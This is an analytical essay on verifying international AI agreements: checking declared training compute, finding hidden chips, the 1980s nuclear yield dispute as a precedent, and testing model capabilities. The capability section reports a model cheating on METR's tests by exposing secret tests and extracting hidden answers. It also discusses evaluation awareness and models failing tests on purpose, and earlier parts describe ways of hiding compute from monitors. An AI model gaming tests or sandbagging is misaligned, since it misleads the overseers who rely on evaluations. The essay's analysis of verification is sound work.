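The counting rule defines what the engineers add up, but the party under investigation still supplies the figures. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of such declarations into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The verifier needs to do all four well, because a violator will exploit whichever it does worst.

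Their RAND working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, another records the data passing between chips, and a third measures physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four tasks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research improves them, and they call the effectiveness of the human layers unclear. They designed the framework for thousands of chips running for several months, whereas the run in the example used a thousand chips for one month.

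The easiest part is establishing how many chips a site has. Inspectors can compare the machines with a register of chips and their owners, look for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account from March 2026 of the institute's earlier research on verification, such inspections could begin almost immediately if governments granted access. They would show the number and type of chips and, with a simple electricity meter, the hours they were running, but not how much of their computing capacity was used.

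Re-running part of the training gives a closer estimate of the compute used. The company hands over its code, its data and the copies of the model saved during training. The engineers choose some stretches of the run at random. For each stretch, they start from the saved copy at its beginning, repeat the declared steps and check that the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Undeclared training between the two copies should produce a mismatch. If the company falsified one stretch in ten, thirty random samples would have about a 4% chance of missing every falsified stretch. If each sample were a thousandth of the run, repeating all thirty would take a cluster of 64 H100s about two weeks. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might fabricate a convincing sequence of copies without doing the declared work, so the engineers would need further tests on the code and data.

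Re-running shows whether the declared work happened. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the body would need compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that the declared work explains. In the example, the site had 720,000 chip-hours. A competent operator who reached 45% utilisation would have needed about 480,000 of them for the declared run, which leaves 240,000 unexplained. The company may have hidden more training in those hours, or its engineers may have used the chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the expected efficiency, with compensation if necessary, but this would help only with future runs.

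Power measurements might show what the chips were doing in the unexplained hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that energy use can be converted into an approximate FLOP figure, but power data alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. The conversion is also very rough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an A100 and found that its most energy-intensive arithmetic used about 25 times as much energy per operation as its least. They then calculated how much hidden work might be impossible to rule out even with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the chip could have computed in its declared number format, because hidden work may use a faster format. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper bound, but they also constructed a case in which an operator hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

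The bound is much lower if the verifier has other rights. It fell to 0.059 under the strictest set of additional restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions. If a thousand H100s behaved like that one A100, which is a large assumption, about 1.5 × 10²³ operations could still go undetected. The company's declared total is 2.3 × 10²³ below the limit, so a finding in its favour would still hold, though narrowly.

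The same signal can also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. He recorded its current while it answered queries or was idle, then used software to flag anything that differed from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

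These results are impressive for a cheap external sensor, but they come from one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, a thousand chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour, although a verifier could reduce this by looking for many chips that change behaviour together. The method also depends on trustworthy reference recordings. When Kimpson added a little training to them, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it was failing. The sensor would be of limited help in the example, where the company has already declared that it was training and the disagreement is about how much. It is better suited to a site whose owner claims to do no training.

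Network equipment offers another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as raw evidence for later checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would also restrict the traffic. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The link could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. The MIRI draft permits such restrictions and requires owners to switch chips off where no check gives enough assurance.

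| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Declarations, usage logs and billing records | Usable now, but the operator controls the records |
| Chip counts, inspections and cameras | Usable now where the host grants access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Re-running samples | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for fabricated records |
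| Power and current sensors | Experiments on single chips in 2026 |
| Recorders on network links | Need development and installation |
| Security features in existing chips | Available on some chips, doubtful against a capable state |
| New security features in chips | Several years before enough chips have them |

Estimates vary on how long the missing pieces would take to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues found that states could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, such as one to pool resources. They judged that rules on what data centres compute could not yet be verified but could be within a few years of serious effort, and that detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify. They thought that monitoring devices separate from the AI chips might take as little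 as several months to design, build and deploy. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious. They expected one such device to need up to two years of design and testing, and most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be, including rapid progress in training methods and efficient training across scattered sites. Their time estimates are more optimistic because they assume that governments will make the effort. The November 2026 power experiments still tested individual chips, so a government negotiating today should rely on inspections and records and plan to add the sensors later.

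### A yes or no without the secrets

B will want to keep most of this evidence secret, and the body needs to learn only whether the compute used was above or below 10²⁴. Harack and colleagues describe how computers could do the sensitive part of the work without showing the material to either side.

During training, equipment in the company's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters calculated from the code, the data and the saved copies of the model. A string reveals nothing about the material, but the company cannot later substitute different material that produces the same string. The body stores the strings. If a dispute arises, the company sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. The computers there check the originals against the strings, re-run the samples, apply the counting rule and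 release a one-word answer. The company could still delete its originals, so the mandate should specify what the body reports if they are missing.

The company has to believe that the neutral computers keep no copy and send out only the answer, so its experts would inspect the program beforehand and monitor every outgoing connection. The accuser has to believe that the computers really run that program, and that the strings came from the actual training run rather than a smaller one staged for the purpose. The origin of the strings is harder to establish, because the equipment that produces them is in the suspect's building.

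That equipment could be the AI chips themselves. Some already support confidential computing, which lets a program process data without the machine's owner being able to read it, and then signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But they expect that a capable attacker could break the current versions, and a government might not trust chips designed in the other country. Harack and colleagues instead propose putting the equipment on the network and enclosing the hardware so that no traffic can bypass it. They acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

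An accuser who may ask repeatedly can soon work out a run's size even from one-word answers, by asking whether it exceeded 10²⁴, then 9 × 10²³, then 8 × 10²³. The mandate should therefore allow only one question per run, on whether it exceeded the limit in the agreement. It should also allow the answer "undetermined" when the limit falls within the estimate's margin of error. In the example, a margin of 30% either way would include the limit, so the engineers could not justify an unqualified "no".

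### Chips that nobody declared

All of these methods examine chips that the body knows about, and a state planning a forbidden run would probably use others. Recording outside traffic, sampling the declared work and measuring power can't detect a run in a building the body doesn't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* why larger sites are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The 1,000 chips in the example draw about one megawatt and can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. That is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

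Counting chips as they leave the factory is more promising. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory they need, so a register of new chips could be fairly complete. Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand sites like the one in the example, though nothing suggests anyone has assembled them that way.

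Careful wording of the mandate can partly deal with this. With the methods above, a body can answer "Did this run on these chips exceed the limit?" more confidently than "Has B exceeded the limit anywhere?" Answering the second question requires intelligence, informants and the right to inspect undeclared sites, and a negative reply from the body would suggest more compliance than its evidence supports. The body can still help if an accuser finds an undeclared site or obtains a copy of a suspicious model. B would then have to show which declared chips trained that model, and the body could report a failure to do so.

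### A limit that loses its meaning

The other objection is that training compute may be the wrong thing for the body to measure. Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that, "useful, though imperfect" in the words of MIRI's summary. The proxy becomes less reliable every year as training methods improve. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that required 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. The company in the example could then train a model with that ability in a month using 37 chips instead of a thousand.

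The two objections reinforce each other. To keep covering the same abilities, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller, harder-to-find sites into scope. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed amount of compute can hold back a capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up.

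Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit at the upper end would make a fact-finding body's job much easier. The thousand H100s in the example would need about 82 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 39% utilisation, and a run that finished within a year would need some 82,000 H100s. A site that large is difficult to hide, and a dispute over a few hundred chips would not matter. But the higher limit would also permit models trained with up to a thousand times the computation that the MIRI draft allows, including some that the parties fear.

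## How the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was disputed and checked

The closest precedent for a ceiling on training compute is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side then had to estimate the other's yields from thousands of kilometres away. They argued over the results for most of the 1980s, and the treaty took sixteen years to enter into force.

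The US and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement to strengthen détente, according to the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. Their delegations drafted the text but left the threshold blank for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill in at their summit.

The two sides also allowed for accidents, because designers cannot predict a new device's exact yield. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out a weakness in the original protocol. The protocol required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification, and nobody would independently check the yields.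 The Senate then withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. As a result, the two countries never exchanged the data that would have improved the measurements. In 1976 both governments announced separately that they would respect the limit anyway, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

### From seismic waves to kilotons

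An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. Seismologists measure the height of the first waves to arrive, called P waves, at stations around the world, correct for distance and convert the result into a magnitude. Waves ten times as high add one to the magnitude. Explosions of known yield then show how magnitude relates to yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

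The slope b is about 0.75 for P waves, so a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by 0.75. The constant a depends on the rock. The United States had declassified enough of its own yields to establish the formula for its Nevada test site (Evernden and Marsh 1987), but it had no such figures for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan.

Nevada was a poor guide to Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude there. Suppose a is 4.1 in Nevada and 4.5 in Kazakhstan, round numbers that differ by 0.4. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would register a magnitude of about 6.13. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would calculate:

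log₁₀(yield) = (6.13 − 4.1) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.71, or about 510 kilotons

The analyst would overestimate the yield of any Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.75), or about 3.4. To avoid this, analysts subtract the offset, which they call the bias, before converting. Much of the later dispute was about the size of the bias. If the true bias is 0.35 and an analyst subtracts only 0.25, a lawful 150-kiloton test appears to be 204 kilotons.

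Seismologists could estimate the bias from surface waves, which travel near the surface and largely miss the hot rock. When they compared P-wave magnitudes with surface-wave magnitudes, the American and Soviet sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used this approach to calibrate the formula for Kazakhstan and confirmed a large bias. An explosion can also release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts the surface waves, so the study relied on tests where this effect was small.

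The drafters could have avoided the conversion by setting the limit as a seismic magnitude, which would have been easier to check than a yield. In June 1974, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a limit of magnitude 5.8 in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974). The two agencies wanted any restriction to apply equally to both countries, but on the round numbers above, this limit would have allowed 185 kilotons in Nevada and only 54 in Kazakhstan.

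### The charges and the seismologists' objections

On 23 January 1984, President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the yield limit (Reagan Library, 1984). He was more definite about several other agreements, which he said the Soviet Union was violating. His administration repeated the finding in a February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985). In *NSDD 161*, a classified U.S. Government directive, officials conceded that the pattern of Soviet testing was ambiguous and verification uncertain, but they upheld the finding.

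Some earlier accusations alleged much larger violations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a claim by Congressman Robin Beard and others that a Soviet test on 14 September 1980 had a yield between 320 and 640 kilotons. The Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues later calculated its yield as 150 kilotons. Differences in rock between the Soviet and Nevada test sites could alone explain the gap, since a formula based on Nevada tests, if left uncorrected, would have put a 150-kiloton Soviet explosion at roughly 510 kilotons.

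The official charge was based on the P-wave magnitudes of several tests in Kazakhstan, which were well above those of American 150-kiloton tests, and on a marked growth in the largest explosions there about two years after the treaty was signed. Magnitudes give reliable yield estimates only with the right bias. Using a bias of 0.35, Sykes and colleagues found that the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with the highest at 161. A lower bias put about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests over the limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it. The yields in Kazakhstan may have grown because the Soviet Union moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

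American officials also exaggerated how much cheating the measurement error would let the Soviet Union hide. Seismologists then usually quoted an uncertainty of a factor of two, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations on test limits, told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below, and the chance of this happening with two such tests was about one in 1,600. A country that cheated could not control the random error, which might as easily make a 300-kiloton test look like 450.

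The same error could make a country that obeyed the limit appear to break it. If the Soviet Union had tested twenty bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. Investigators therefore had to look at the whole series of tests. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit, where police allow for radar error, and suggested that a violation should be considered likely only if the estimate reached 180 to 190 kilotons.

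The administration had some reason for doubt. Most of the evidence for the bias was indirect, and over the previous decade scientific panels had repeatedly recommended a larger correction. But outsiders could not repeat the official calculation, because the constants in the government's formula were classified. The government's own specialists also disagreed with the charge. On 26 February 1987, Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, testified that statistical studies found Soviet testing consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Twelve days later, Reagan sent Congress another report that kept the charge of a likely violation. His covering message is at the Reagan Library (1987).

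### Measuring at each other's test sites

The administration's preferred remedy was CORRTEX, a technique that measures an explosion from a few metres away. Engineers drill a second hole beside the bomb's and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable and shortens the circuit. Equipment on the surface records how quickly the circuit shortens, and the engineers calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons.

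CORRTEX required foreign engineers to be present at every test they measured. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union refused even to reopen negotiations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. Its position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In May 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. In July 1987, Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a Soviet test with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments.

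That December, the two governments agreed to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's sites, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. The Joint Verification Experiment, as they called it, was meant to make it easier to agree on verification measures, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988) about the first explosion. That explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

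Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion from seismic waves, using formulas they already had. They got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that earlier seismic estimates of Soviet tests, and the finding of compliance based on them, had been sound. One test is limited evidence, especially since their uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level corresponds to about 1.6 at the usual 95%. Other data later supported their conclusion. In 1989, Soviet scientists published yields for some earlier tests at the site, and adding these hardly changed a magnitude formula fitted without them.

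The White House drew a different lesson from the Soviet explosion. In a statement the same day (Reagan Library, 1988), it said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. If Sykes and Ekstrom were right, however, the CORRTEX measurements mostly confirmed that seismologists could estimate yields without the cables.

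In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. If either side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other had the right to measure it on site with methods such as CORRTEX. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. Each side could also use seismic stations on the other's territory. A commission of the two governments would discuss disagreements, and no outsider would decide them.

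### What ended the dispute

Better measurement answered the question, but the administration kept its charge even after its own laboratory had testified against it. By 1988 most seismologists thought that newer methods could reduce the uncertainty factor from two to about 1.5, or to 1.3 once on-site measurements had calibrated the Soviet site. The standard of proof had also tightened, from a factor of two, which American officials considered adequate in 1974, to 1.3 in the 1980s. Many suspected that the new figure was chosen because the administration claimed that accuracy for CORRTEX.

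Access to the test site better explains the treaty's ratification. The administration had refused to ratify without better verification, and ratification followed once the new protocol provided it. American engineers could now measure a Soviet explosion with their own cable placed beside the bomb, so they no longer had to argue about the effect of Kazakhstan's rock on yield estimates. Access also met the objection that the yields in the original data exchange would have come from the Soviet government with no independent check, which seismology alone could not do.

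But the Soviet Union could have allowed this access in 1984 and did not. CORRTEX already existed, so the main change was political. The two countries agreed on the joint experiment the day after Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Better relations probably also made the accusation less useful in Washington. In an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Pike and Rich (1984) wrote that Senate conservatives had demanded the original report to show that arms control should be shelved. They and the Heritage Foundation were both advocates in the dispute, so neither is a neutral source on the other side's motives.

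Better relations between the two governments seem to have mattered most, because they opened the test sites. Even so, the United States still wanted the right in 1990 to measure every large Soviet test itself. If the instruments in 1988 had shown that seismologists had been underestimating Soviet yields by half, the new access would probably have revived the dispute.

### What a neutral body could have added

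No neutral body ever ruled on the yields. In the mid-1980s, one could have done useful work without entering a test site if it had been asked only which bias to apply when estimating the yields of explosions in Kazakhstan. It would have reported a number with a margin of error, which anyone could have used to recalculate the yields of the disputed tests. It might also have been asked whether the series as a whole was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. The governments would have decided what allowance to make for accidental breaches and whether to accuse anyone of cheating.

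Suitable experts were available outside the two countries. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal and the British seismologist Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions at the Soviet site using measurements from stations around the world. A panel of such people could have asked the United States to disclose its constants and the Soviet Union to disclose some yields. Both might have refused, but the panel could have reported their refusal. Its finding would not have bound Reagan, who had already overridden his own specialists, but senators would have found it harder to dismiss than the work of American academics who favoured a test ban.

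A neutral team could have helped even more before anyone made an accusation. If the treaty had let it measure one or two explosions at each site in 1974, it could have determined the bias before either side knew which answer would help its case. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to let the team in. A treaty on AI could try something similar for utilisation, which affects compute estimates much as the rock affected yield estimates. Engineers from a neutral body could watch a training run of known size in each country and record its utilisation. They would have to repeat this for new chips and training methods.

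## Deciding whether an AI model has reached a capability

A model's abilities are less definite than the size of its training run, which is fixed once the run ends, like the yield of a nuclear test, even if nobody can measure it exactly. Whether a model can break into a company's network depends on the network, the model's tools, how long it may work and how many times it may try. Two teams can therefore test the same model under different conditions and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

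Governments may still prefer a capability threshold, because compute is only a proxy for what they fear. If they choose one, they have to write the test conditions into the mandate.

### Turning "can" into a checkable question

Suppose A and B promise not to train any model that can take over a company's computer network without human help. A fact-finding body could argue for months about that wording. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, words its own results more carefully. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 will complete 80% of the cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate would mean little without its two conditions, which are that the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each task and that the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection.

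A mandate for A and B would need about the same level of detail.

| Part of the question | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model | The version that finished training on 1 March, without the company's safety filters |
| Tasks | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the developer has not seen |
| Tools | Any software the testers choose, including the developer's own |
| Effort | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
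| Attempts | 200 |
| Scoring | Only full control of the network counts, and exploiting a fault in the test does not |
| Confidence | "Yes" if the 95% interval for the success rate lies entirely above 50% |

The filters matter because customers often get a more restricted model than the one the developer tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports cyber results for the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that reflect a special level of access, not the default settings. Someone who stole a copy of the model could also run it without the company's filters.

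The limit on effort can by itself change whether a model appears to have a capability. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over several years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do. A body deciding whether a model is dangerous should instead allow as much effort as a serious attacker could apply.

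### Three scores from one set of runs

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a problem with the scoring rule when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so testers give the model tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to the results, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

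METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR treated these attempts.

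| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three results robust.

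If A and B had set their limit at 48 hours, METR's standard rule would have given a "no", counting cheating as success would have suggested a "yes", and discarding the attempts would have left the question open. The right rule depends on whether the two governments fear models that do long research projects alone or models that hack. Testers learn little about the first ability from a stolen answer, but the theft is evidence of the second. A mandate could avoid the choice by requiring testers to repair the fault and run the task again, although a model this good at finding faults might find another. The mandate would also need to specify the wording of the instructions, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

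METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of the two danger levels in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below the lower level, High. METR based its judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be correct, but a foreign government would object that the main test had failed and that part of the remaining evidence came from the developer.

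It would also object to the terms of access, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty body would need the right to report its conclusion without the developer's approval.

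### The software around the model

The choice of tools can affect a model's result as much as the scoring. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

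More reasoning effort did not make up for the plainer, standard harness, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. A mandate that limited tokens or money but did not specify the harness would therefore have done little to settle whether Astra had reached the capability.

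ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's best support. The higher score is the better guide for a limit on dangerous abilities, because whoever holds the model can build or copy the software. The case for using the standard harness is stronger if companies are competing for something, such as permission to train a larger model.

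Developers now have a commercial reason to find the settings that raise a score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had improved Sol's results. Some of the press then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. Under a capability limit, a developer would want the low score, and its engineers would know best which settings to leave off. The mandate should therefore require the developer to hand over its own harness and let the testers choose the settings.

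### How many attempts are enough

Even with every other condition settled, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the same model later completed it in 6 of 10.

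Suppose the agreement covers any model that succeeds more than half the time. Ten attempts are too few to show whether a model with three successes, or one with six, is covered. For three successes, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes about 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as often. For six successes, the same calculation gives about 26% to 88%, so both intervals include 50%.

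A model that succeeded exactly half the time would get three or fewer successes in 17% of such tests, and six or more in 38%. The results do not even firmly show that the newer version is better at this attack. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, which is better evidence of improvement.

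With ten attempts, the confidence interval excludes 50% only if the model succeeds at most once or at least nine times. If the model's true success rate were 60%, testers would need about 200 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was above 50%. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, those attempts could take 20 billion tokens.

A drafter could reduce the cost of testing by counting completed steps, which gives more information per attempt than recording only a pass or fail. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in the first test, against 16 for the next best model. But the steps differ in difficulty, and a model that completes 22 of them has not taken over the network.

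Alternatively, the threshold could be a single success in ten attempts, which all of these results would meet. This may be closer to the danger, because attackers can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to the network. A success there shows that a model can attack small, poorly defended networks, which is a narrower capability than most governments would mean by "cyberattack".

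### When a model or its developer holds back

If a model completes a task under supervision without cheating, it can do the task. A failure has more possible explanations. In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get past first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

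Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same calculation as before. After sixty straight failures, the upper limit is about 6%. These figures hold only if the model performs in the test as it would anywhere else.

That assumption is becoming harder to defend. A model that recognises a test might do worse than it could, for instance if its training had taught it that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. Neither finding shows that a model failed on purpose, but once a fact-finding body knows that a model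 can recognise a test, it can no longer treat the model's failure as proof that it lacks the capability.

METR raises a similar concern about future models that misbehave less in tests. Such models may have improved or learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks outsiders could not tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A developer can make a model seem less capable by supplying an earlier version, withholding its best software, or training the model to fail at the kind of task in the test. The people who know how to get the best performance from a model usually work for its developer, and under a capability limit they would have a reason not to try.

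More access helps with both problems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, distinguish testers who can only use a model as a customer would from those who can examine its internal workings and train it further. Further training helps testers check for hidden ability. If a small amount of training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. The mandate would have to limit this training, because enough of it would teach the model something new, and the developer could fairly complain.

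Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues instead that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He is right about tests that are much easier than the real task, provided the model performs as well as it can. Righetti would therefore start from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with a model's help, and design practical tests from there. The same approach would help a fact-finding body, because the parties would have less room to argue about what a "yes" meant.

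### Treaties that would act on a finding

Under some proposals, a finding about a model would trigger a legal duty. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first published its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in 2024. The treaty's members would include at least the United States and China, and it would be triggered if AI came "too close to loss of control". Scholefield and colleagues later turned the idea into a procedure.

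National AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its internal workings. They could also require the developer to provide a safety case showing that risks are below a stated level. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

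This mandate is broad, because the institutes would set the compute threshold, choose the tests and make the judgment that triggers a pause, leaving governments to enforce it. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on how much danger a society will tolerate, which no test can measure. Scholefield and colleagues do address hidden ability, because the institutes have to be convinced that a model is safe enough, so any doubt counts against the developer. But as they acknowledge, the UK institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and an institute that took this literally could never approve a model.

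The treaty also does not specify how A would trust a finding about a model from B. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. In early 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

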